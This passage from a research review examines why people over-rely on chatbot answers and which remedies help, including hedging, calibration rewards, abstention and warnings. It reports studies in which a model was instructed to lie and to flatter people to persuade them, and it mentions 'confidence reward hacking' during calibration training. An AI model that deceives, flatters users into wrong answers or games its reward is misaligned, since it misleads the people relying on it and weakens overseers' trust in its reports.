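If people treat any explanation as a sign of competence, a bad one should persuade about as well as a good one. Theta's explanations allow a rough test of this, because three of the 12 written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans who live in Brazil at more than two thirds, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half.

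People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. So some people noticed, as the vigilance view predicts, but most still accepted the answer even though its own explanation disproved it. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

People in the study by Si and colleagues used contradictions in the same way. Self-contradiction was the most common reason they gave for rejecting a wrong explanation (41%). For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

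Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue for and against each claim, and showed another group the two arguments side by side. This comes close to holding fluency constant, because the same model wrote both. If fluency alone persuaded people, they would have had little basis for choosing between the arguments.

| What people saw | Correct where the single explanation was right | Correct where it was wrong |
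|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

People who saw both arguments did better than those without help on both sets of claims, which suggests that they got something from the content. In 42% of the comments analysed, people said that they had compared the strength of the arguments. But in 27%, they said that both arguments had reached the same conclusion, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given. That revealed which side was easier for it to defend. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

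Showing both sides reduced overreliance, but it also made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. They had to weigh two arguments instead of accepting one verdict, and some of the false arguments were convincing. In one, ChatGPT supported a false claim by repeating that a baseball manager ranked third in all-time wins. He ranked fifth, but a reader couldn't tell that from the argument alone.

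Sources let people check facts like these. In the Theta experiment, adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant ones might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

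People may also mistake an explanation for an account of the model's reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether an explanation seems understandable, whether it helps people achieve their goals, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting the model's process. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 16 ChatGPT users before their main experiment, nine saw its responses as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers.

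That belief would have misled them about Theta, because the researchers produced its explanations by giving ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and then asking why it was correct. Someone who takes a tidy derivation as a record of careful work may trust the answer more than the derivation justifies, even without checking any of the steps.

### An experiment on prose alone

The studies of style mostly measured ratings or intentions, and the experiments that measured decisions added or removed whole explanations. None of these experiments measured how far people moved toward the same advice when only the prose differed. The evidence that style affects what people think of an answer is fairly good, but there is very little evidence that fluency alone affects what they do.

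A judge-advisor experiment with numerical estimates could fill this gap. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four versions of the chatbot's answer:

- The number alone.
- The number and its reasons in plain, slightly awkward prose.
- The same number and reasons in polished prose.
- The polished version at twice the length, with the same claims restated.

Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of fluency, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of length. Comparing the first and second would show the combined effect of reasons and the extra words needed to give them. Each person would see only one version, so that no version looked better or worse by contrast. Because every group would get the same numbers, random assignment would balance across groups how far the advice was from people's first estimates.

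Before the experiment, separate readers would list the claims in each version and rate how confident it sounded. If the polished version seemed to make an extra claim or sounded more confident, the researchers would rewrite it.

The experiment would need to be large. Researchers need roughly 16 / d² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. If polish changed the weight of advice by 0.2 standard deviations, close to its effect on intended reliance in the financial study, they would need about 400 people per group, or 1,600 across four groups. Having each person answer several questions could reduce that number.

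The chatbot's number should also be right for some questions and wrong for others. Suppose the man's first guess is 100 tiles, the chatbot's answer is 160, and polish raises the weight he gives its advice from 0.35 to 0.45. He then orders 127 tiles instead of 121. That is 6 tiles closer to the right number if he needs 155, but 6 tiles further from it if he needs only 105 because the walls measure 3.8 square metres, not 5.8.

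However, polished writing might affect the two cases differently. Clear prose could make it easier for him to notice that the chatbot has the wrong measurement. He would then give a wrong answer less weight when it was polished than when it was awkward, so fluency would reduce overreliance.

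## Whether experience, feedback and incentives correct reliance

A man who orders 160 tiles on a chatbot's advice and needs only 105 will probably trust it less next time. In most experiments on chatbot advice, people have little chance to learn this way because they see only a few answers and often never find out which were right. Some recent studies have looked at what happens when people use a model repeatedly, learn whether its answers were right, or earn money for accuracy.

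### Five conversations with one advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reports four experiments on whether people learn how accurate a model is. In three, US undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Most then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

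The table shows how often students switched to the model's answer in that last conversation:

| Last question | Feedback after each answer | Model always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
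| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students followed a model with a good record much more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the model's record made no clear difference. Students followed the model that had given four wrong answers in a row somewhat more (48% versus 38%), but that gap could be due to chance.

The 67% is a rate of overreliance because the model was defending a wrong answer in that conversation, and students had been 95% sure of the right one on average. They had good reason to trust a model that had been right four times out of four, but they could not tell from that record when it would next be wrong.

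Jones and colleagues found that trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. They had expected people to start out wary and gradually come to trust a good advisor. Even after feedback exposed mistakes, trust did not fall far if students were unsure of their own answer. They rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them still adopted its last answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

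People in Pescetelli and Yeung's dot experiment did learn about advisors without feedback, but they had far more practice than the students Jones and colleagues tested, and when they felt sure, they could use an advisor's agreement as a clue to its accuracy. Jones and colleagues removed that clue. Their students had been confidently wrong on half of the first four questions, and the model disagreed with them on half of those four, however accurate it was. Chatbot users may still be able to make some use of the clue.

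The experiments also did not vary how confident the model sounded, so they test whether people track a model's accuracy but not whether they penalise it for unjustified confidence.

### Bare hints and human persuaders

In the experiment on confidently right answers, about half of the students saw only a message naming the model's answer, with no conversation. These messages changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. This fits the idea that people need reasons to give up a settled opinion, even if they will accept an answer without reasons when undecided.

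Students also learned which hints to trust. With feedback, they followed the last hint 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if those hints had been wrong. A good record did not have a clearly larger effect in conversations. People may therefore learn that a model's answers are useful much as they learn to trust a gauge, without building a relationship with it.

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. At the end of their conversations, they agreed with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start. When the two sides initially disagreed in the first conversation, participants came to agree with the model 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time.

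The human persuaders were ordinary participants, and about half the time they had to defend an answer they had not chosen. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. So the experiment shows that GPT-5 was more persuasive than a layperson on factual questions, but it doesn't show that people prefer advice from AI. Maier and colleagues found no clear difference in influence between a model's advice and a person's advice on donations.

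A record of correct answers made only the model more persuasive. In the last conversation, people adopted the model's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 51% and 45%. This may be because the humans explained even right answers badly. When defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model.

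### True claims and flattery

Jones and colleagues found that when the model disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. These figures pool the first and last conversations, excluding those in which the model's record could have affected the comparison. If true claims were much more persuasive than false ones, people could avoid many mistakes without feedback.

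The estimated advantage for true claims grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. People who were confident and right were harder to talk out of their answer. Unsure people were about as easy to mislead as to correct, and people mostly consult a chatbot when they are unsure. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these tricky questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

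Resisting a false claim did not necessarily make people trust the model less afterwards. Students who received no feedback rejected false claims more often than true ones in the early conversations, but at the end the always-wrong model influenced them as much as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

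The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. After adjustment for other tactics, the odds of persuasion were 1.8 times as high when the model used flattery. That is equivalent, for example, to persuading about 73% of people instead of 60%. But a model may flatter people because they are already changing their minds. Flattery in the model's opening message also predicted persuasion, even after adjustment for how the person had opened the conversation, which makes this explanation less likely without ruling it out. Nobody has yet randomly varied flattery in this kind of experiment. If flattery does persuade people, it is a clear source of miscalibrated persuasiveness, because a compliment is not evidence that an answer is right.

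### When people could say "I don't know"

Students in those experiments had to choose an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could either consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, or were shown its answers automatically, and those answers were almost always wrong.

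When no money was at stake, people without the AI declined to answer 17–44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, and people with it declined 1–6%. The share of right answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. So besides using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, people gave up right answers they would otherwise have given. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

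Three of the experiments also tested incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results when the researchers reminded people of these payments before every question:

| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
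| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When paid, people requested the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more questions right, but they still did much worse than people without the AI. At these rates they would lose 0.76 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 = 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for paid participants without the AI.

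The participants may still have taken the payments into account. Under these payments, it makes sense to answer whenever one is more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with the AI were 74% sure on average, so answering was reasonable given their confidence. Their mistake was believing the AI, so a larger payment would help only if it led them to doubt or check its answers.

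Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, which could be criticized as biasing the result. They reply that if the AI had usually been right, following it would have been sensible, and a drop in "I don't know" answers would not have been a problem. Their design does show that people say "I don't know" less often when an AI's answer is available, even if that answer is wrong.

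The participants did not know that the AI's advice was worthless. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has a reason to trust one about films, and these participants never learned that their answers were wrong. The experiments therefore can't show that people were unreasonable. They also can't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, because GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got all but the hardest of the six questions right, and access to one of them would probably have raised people's scores. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually right. They probably would, since people seem to have had trouble telling that the AI's answers were wrong in these experiments.

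### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this objection by randomly varying whether the AI was right. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their questions had a tempting wrong answer. A question of this type might ask how long 100 tilers need to tile 100 bathrooms if 5 tilers need 5 hours to tile 5 bathrooms. Many people think of 100 hours, but the answer is 5 hours.

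In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and then followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71% right when it was right and 32% when it was wrong.

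The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without it also got more than half of the questions wrong, and many of them presumably chose the same tempting answer. The experiment also didn't record how carefully people thought, so some who seemed to surrender to the chatbot may have examined its answer and missed the mistake.

Access to the chatbot could also be useful despite the mistakes. If it is right with probability p, people do better with it when

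71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) > 45.8

which is true when p is above about 36%. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access did slightly better overall. They were also more confident (77% versus 65%), and their confidence was not clearly lower if they had received more wrong answers.

Another experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback together. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%), so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The chatbot's accuracy varied at random, so they could not have used its record to decide which answers to doubt, and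 must have thought harder about the questions themselves.

That extra thought also improved their answers when they had no chatbot:

| Condition | Right without payment or feedback | Right with both |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Compared with answering alone, wrong advice from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the control group and about 19 in the paid group. Paid participants rejected more wrong advice, but there is no sign that it harmed them less. The chatbot would have had to be right about 53% of the time to help the paid group, compared with about 31% for the control group. These comparisons are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

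Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Payment alone helped only modestly with the film questions, and feedback alone made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Feedback may therefore matter more, but the tasks also differed in whether thinking harder could help. It could help a person work out the tilers' time, but not recall the colour of a uniform they had forgotten.

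### How taking advice changes confidence

In the film and puzzle experiments, people with access to AI were more confident in answers that were often wrong. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) examined whether advice also changes people's confidence in their own ability and in the AI. Participants planned events, such as a camping trip or a dinner party, with suggestions from GPT-4.

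In one experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's suggestions, and they chose to see them for 81% of events. People who were less sure of themselves and surer of the AI asked more often. Those who took advice became more confident in the AI, while those who declined it became more confident in themselves. Because people chose for themselves, the advice may not have caused these changes. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly decided which of 300 people got advice, and getting it increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

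The advice made plans more complete. In the first experiment, plans made with it contained 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. But the researchers had removed one important step from each set of suggestions, and only 15% of the plans made with advice included that step, compared with 30% of those made without it. The size of this effect is uncertain, because people who asked for advice may have been worse planners to begin with and GPT-4 scored the plans. Still, an omission is easy to miss, because the suggestions shown can all be sound.

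If advice makes people surer of both themselves and the AI, they may see less need to check the AI's advice next time. Colombatto and colleagues did not give people feedback, so their experiments can't show how long this confidence would last if the plans went badly.

### How often people question answers in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users of ChatGPT and other chatbots responded to answers, using conversations that the users had shared publicly or agreed to share with researchers. A language model classified what each user wrote next. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases and carried on in the rest.

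This rate may overstate or understate vigilance. Users who continued without questioning an answer may have checked it elsewhere, and the data leave out users who never replied. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it only asks the same chatbot again. The researchers also did not know which answers were wrong, so they could not tell whether users questioned those answers.

Hedges made little difference to how users responded. Relative to carrying on, asking for support was about 10% more common after an answer that expressed uncertainty than after one that didn't, and disputing the answer was about 4% more common. Laboratory experiments have found that hedges affect reliance much more, but people can rely less on an answer without telling the chatbot.

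Answers rarely gave users a source to check. About 32% appeared to invoke research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The gap is still large but probably smaller than these figures suggest, because only about two thirds of the cases in a small audit really invoked an authority, and the saved conversations may have lost some sources.

There was also little sign that questioning one answer led users to question the next. Users who had questioned the previous answer were 25 percentage points more likely to question the current one, but mostly because some conversations involved more questioning throughout. Within a conversation, Biswas and Lin's estimates of the effect ranged from −3 to +8 points, depending on the method. Users questioned answers especially often in conversations about technical problems, perhaps because a crashing program gives immediate feedback.

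### Which conditions hold in daily use

The vigilance view holds up well when people quickly learn that an advisor was wrong, as when code fails to run or someone who asked how many tiles to buy has boxes left over. But the outcome of financial or career advice may take years and depend on many things besides the advice.

People learn slowly even from prompt feedback if mistakes are rare. An advisor that is right 90% of the time would almost never make four mistakes in a row, so students who saw that happen had overwhelming evidence that theirs was less accurate. Telling a good chatbot from a slightly worse one is much harder. In 20 answers, a 90%-accurate chatbot makes two mistakes on average, but an 80%-accurate one has about a 21% chance of making two or fewer. Even a user who checked all 20 answers could easily confuse them.

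People must also act on the mistakes they notice, which many of the students did not do. And they must be able to check new answers, which is easier with a puzzle than with a forgotten fact.

In other ways, though, daily life may encourage more vigilance than these experiments did. People care more about their own health or money than about 10 cents, and Jones and colleagues did not pay students for accuracy. Regular users also have hundreds of conversations instead of five, and they can consult other sources or switch to another chatbot.

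### A field study of regular users

A six-month study of regular chatbot users could show which of these differences matter. Researchers would randomly assign each user one of two existing models, one better at medical questions and the other at legal ones, and would not instruct either model to mislead anyone. About twice a week, an app would pick a factual question the user had just asked, record the user's own answer and confidence, show the model's answer, and then record the user's final answer.

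Experts would later establish the right answer. Half of the users would learn it within a day and the rest at the end of the study, but the researchers would correct dangerous mistakes immediately. The researchers would not ask a further group for a first answer, to test whether asking for one makes people more careful.

The study would need to be large because the model's mistakes are uncommon. Each user would answer about 52 of these questions. If the model got 10% of them wrong and the user initially disagreed with half of those wrong answers, each user would provide only two or three chances to observe overreliance. That is too few to judge individuals, but 2,000 users would provide about 5,200 chances, which is enough to compare groups.

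If vigilance works in daily life, users should gradually follow each model less in its weaker subject, even without feedback from the researchers. If only users who get feedback do this, people can learn, but their ordinary experience doesn't teach them enough. The researchers could also randomly make each model sound certain or modest while keeping its answers the same. This would test the vigilance view's prediction that the certain version loses its extra influence as users discover its mistakes.

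## Remedies that change the model's answer

Most chatbot users get too little feedback to learn which answers to doubt. Developers could instead change the answers so that wrong ones are easier to recognise. They can instruct or train a model to express its confidence more accurately, mark the uncertain parts of an answer, have the model decline some questions, or add a warning.

A good remedy should lower acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Suppose people accept 80% of both. A remedy that cuts acceptance to 50% for wrong answers and 75% for right ones passes this test, but one that cuts both to 60% fails because it only makes people warier, as hedging every answer did in the earlier example. The test requires a mix of right and wrong answers and a record of which ones people accepted, and few studies of these remedies have both.

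### Instructing the model to hedge

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to express its uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, looked for instructions that make a model's wording match its internal confidence. They split each answer into separate claims and had a language model rate how decisively the answer words each one, from 0 to 1. They measured internal confidence by checking each claim against repeated answers to the same question. The score for an answer is

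faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence

Suppose a chatbot gives the answer "You need 160 tiles, and they probably come in boxes of 25." The first claim has a decisiveness of 1 but an internal confidence of 0.6. The second has a decisiveness of 0.6 and an internal confidence of 0.7. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.25, so the answer scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

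MetaFaith uses a "master prompt" to have a strong model, such as GPT-4o, write instructions for other models. The developer then gives one of these instructions to the chatbot, which follows it in every conversation. The most effective instructions describe the chatbot as very good at judging its own certainty and include examples of hedges. The method needs no training, so it also works on models whose inner workings a company keeps private.

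On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 when only told to express uncertainty and 0.75 with MetaFaith's instructions. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of those instructions describing the chatbot's self-knowledge but kept the examples of hedges, it still scored about 0.69. The examples and the rest of the instructions therefore account for about two thirds of the gain, although Liu and colleagues call the description crucial.

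Human annotators preferred MetaFaith's answers to those produced by the simple instruction 83% of the time. This result doesn't show whether MetaFaith would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. The method also matches wording to the model's consistency, not its accuracy.

### Rewriting answers with suitable hedges

Developers can also leave the model alone and edit its answers afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

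1. Estimate the model's confidence. The most effective method was to ask the question 20 times and count how many answers had the same meaning.
2. Correct the estimate, using questions with known answers. If answers that the model gives 80% of the time are right only 60% of the time, the correction turns 80% into about 60%.
3. Look up hedges that convey the corrected confidence, in a list that records how sure each phrase sounds.
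4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those hedges.

If the chatbot answered "160 tiles" in 16 of 20 attempts, the man might read "You probably need 160 tiles" instead of "You need 160 tiles".

Yeh and colleagues tested this rewriting method on five open models and three sets of questions. When they estimated confidence from repeated answers, rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45–59%. It also did better than telling the models to hedge. However, the study used three small language models instead of human readers, and language models also rated the phrases in the list.

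Lower calibration error doesn't guarantee that the remedy would pass the test. The correction changes the confidence levels but normally keeps the answers ranked in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. If the original confidence levels did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the correction would give every answer about the same confidence, like the flat chatbot that labels every answer "75% sure".

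### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can change both the answer and the confidence that comes with it. When developers train a model on questions with known answers, they usually give it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure it sounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state the probability that its answer was right, and subtracted a penalty known as the Brier score:

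reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different confidence. The term (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so the model loses least by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Subtracting the average penalty from p, the average number of points for correctness, gives

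average reward = p² − (q − p)²

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

An honest model scores p² on average. This is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has an incentive to give its best answer. The penalty alone would not provide this incentive, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

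Some other proper scoring rules have the same problem even when the model gets a point for being right. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while an absurd answer stated with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty must be bounded, as the Brier score is, for the combined reward to favour the best answer.

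A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with the new reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward cut calibration error from 37 points to 3 and left accuracy almost unchanged (62.1% versus 63.0%). Discrimination, which matters more than calibration for helping people reject wrong answers, rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69. On six other sets of questions, discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.68, but calibration error fell only from 46 points to 21. Users who relied on the model's exact confidence figures could therefore still be badly misled on unfamiliar subjects.

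Later work has varied the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves a similar result for a model that chooses from a fixed set of confidence levels, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, where reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but a model may not learn it in training.

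Damani and colleagues tested their model only on benchmarks. The model also states its confidence as a number, and training it to do so may not improve its everyday wording. GPT-5, for example, signalled its errors much better with numbers than with hedges.

### Training against a simulated listener

An older method trains the model's wording directly and has passed a small test on people. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model played a listener who did not know the answers. The researchers blanked out each answer, so the listener had to decide whether to accept it based on the surrounding wording.

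The researchers then ranked the responses. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked highest. Right answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last. They trained the first model to prefer the higher-ranked response in each pair. Training it only to win acceptance would have made it more persuasive whether or not it was right.

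In the test on people, five annotators judged the answers that Mistral 7B, a small model, gave to 100 questions before and after this training. The researchers presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game and left out questions whose answers the annotators knew.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
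| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 35 percentage points and acceptance of right ones by only 3. The heuristic view would predict this if confidence became a better guide to accuracy, since people could keep using the same shortcut and make fewer mistakes.

Some of the improvement may have come from the model declining to answer. In a separate automated test, the trained model gave no answer to about 25% of questions, compared with 1% before training. It also became blunter when it was right. Asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it said it was 100% confident and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers warn that people may find this off-putting. The study used only five annotators and one small model, so it shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work for people using current chatbots.

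### Marking the uncertain parts

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, so marking the doubtful ones should help people more than a single warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this on 192 people who answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Everyone saw the same answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no marks. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step in the argument, or red shading on uncertain words, based on token probabilities.

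| Uncertainty marks | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| On the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| On each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| On single words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Marking single words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, with increases for both right and wrong answers. Marking the whole answer or each step did not significantly change overall agreement, but it lowered people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 out of 5 without marks to 4.09 with marks on the whole answer and 3.96 with marks on each step.

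None of the marks significantly changed how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, and none made people's final answers more accurate. One likely reason is that the model's reported uncertainty was often low for wrong answers. Token probabilities also measure how predictable a word is rather than whether a claim is true. For example, a model's uncertainty between "doctor" and "physician" may concern only the choice of word, not the medical facts. If most of an answer is unshaded, people may also assume the unshaded parts have been verified, though the experiment did not test this.

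The researchers estimated uncertainty differently for each kind of mark, as developers would in practice. The results therefore compare whole designs and can't isolate the effect of where the marks appear.

### Declining to answer

When a model responds "I don't know", people can't accept a wrong answer from it, but they also miss some right ones. In the earlier hedging example, people accepted 80% of a chatbot's 100 answers, 56 of them right and 24 wrong. If the chatbot declined to answer 30 of the questions, 20 of which it would have got wrong, it would give 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. At the same acceptance rate, people would accept 48 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

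Declining to answer some questions may also change how people treat the answers a chatbot does give. If people trusted a selective chatbot more and accepted 95% of its answers, they would accept 57 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones. They would therefore accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than if it had answered everything.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether selectivity has this effect. They had 455 people each make eight financial decisions, choosing an option before and after hearing from an AI. The AI advised one group every time, but showed the other group the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would advise when it judged its input beneficial. They measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation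 on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of declining differed significantly between participants who felt expert and those who did not, though the fall in the second group could be due to chance. The accuracy of people's first choices did not predict how they responded, so their response seems to have depended on whether they felt expert.

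Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves experts tire of comparing each recommendation with their own view, and that an occasional break helps. These participants did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to give a recommendation (2.1 versus 2.6 out of 5). But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference.

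The experiment can't show whether declining reduces overreliance, because the AI never recommended a bad option. The researchers also made it decline at random, to separate people's reaction to a selective advisor from any improvement in its advice. A real chatbot should decline when it is likely to be wrong. If it did so reliably, people would be right to accept its remaining answers more often, and those who don't feel expert might be worse off for trusting it less.

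### General warnings

Many chatbots display the same line, such as "AI can make mistakes", under every answer, so people can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. The line might still help by prompting them to think, as randomly placed hedges seem to have done in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found some support for this. In it, 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5, a third of them true, a third subtly false and a third blatantly false. In one true answer, the sun looks white from space; in the subtly false version it looks pale violet, and in the blatantly false one, neon green. About half of the participants saw each answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

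| Answers | Average rating without warning (1–5) | Average rating with warning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without lowering ratings of true ones, as a warning should. But the effects were small, and people rated the answers instead of acting on them. Rating accuracy may itself have made people more critical than in ordinary use. The researchers had also told the model to invent the falsehoods, which may be easier to spot than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

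More detailed warnings can reduce trust without making people feel better able to decide when to use a chatbot. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the standard warning that AI can make mistakes while viewing sample health conversations. The other groups first read cards that described specific risks and gave examples of bad answers. Some cards focused on health, and some also explained how language models produce such errors.

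The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how errors arise made no clear difference. People's confidence in deciding when to rely on AI did not differ significantly between the standard line (3.97) and the cards (3.85). This effect depended on how much people already knew about AI, and the cards were associated with greater confidence among those who knew more.

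The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help managing a condition, but not for emotional companionship. This difference could be sensible if the risks are greater for medical questions. But the experiment did not ask people to accept or reject right and wrong answers, so lower trust could have protected them from bad advice or put them off good advice. Because the comparison group also saw the standard line, the experiment can't show whether that line has any effect.

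## Remedies that change how people use the answer

Hedges and uncertainty marks help only if they fall mainly on wrong answers, and often they don't. Other remedies leave the answer as it is and change what people do with it. Some make people answer the question themselves first or wait, some help them check the evidence, and some give them a second opinion. Like hedges, these remedies help only if they lower acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

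### Answering first and waiting

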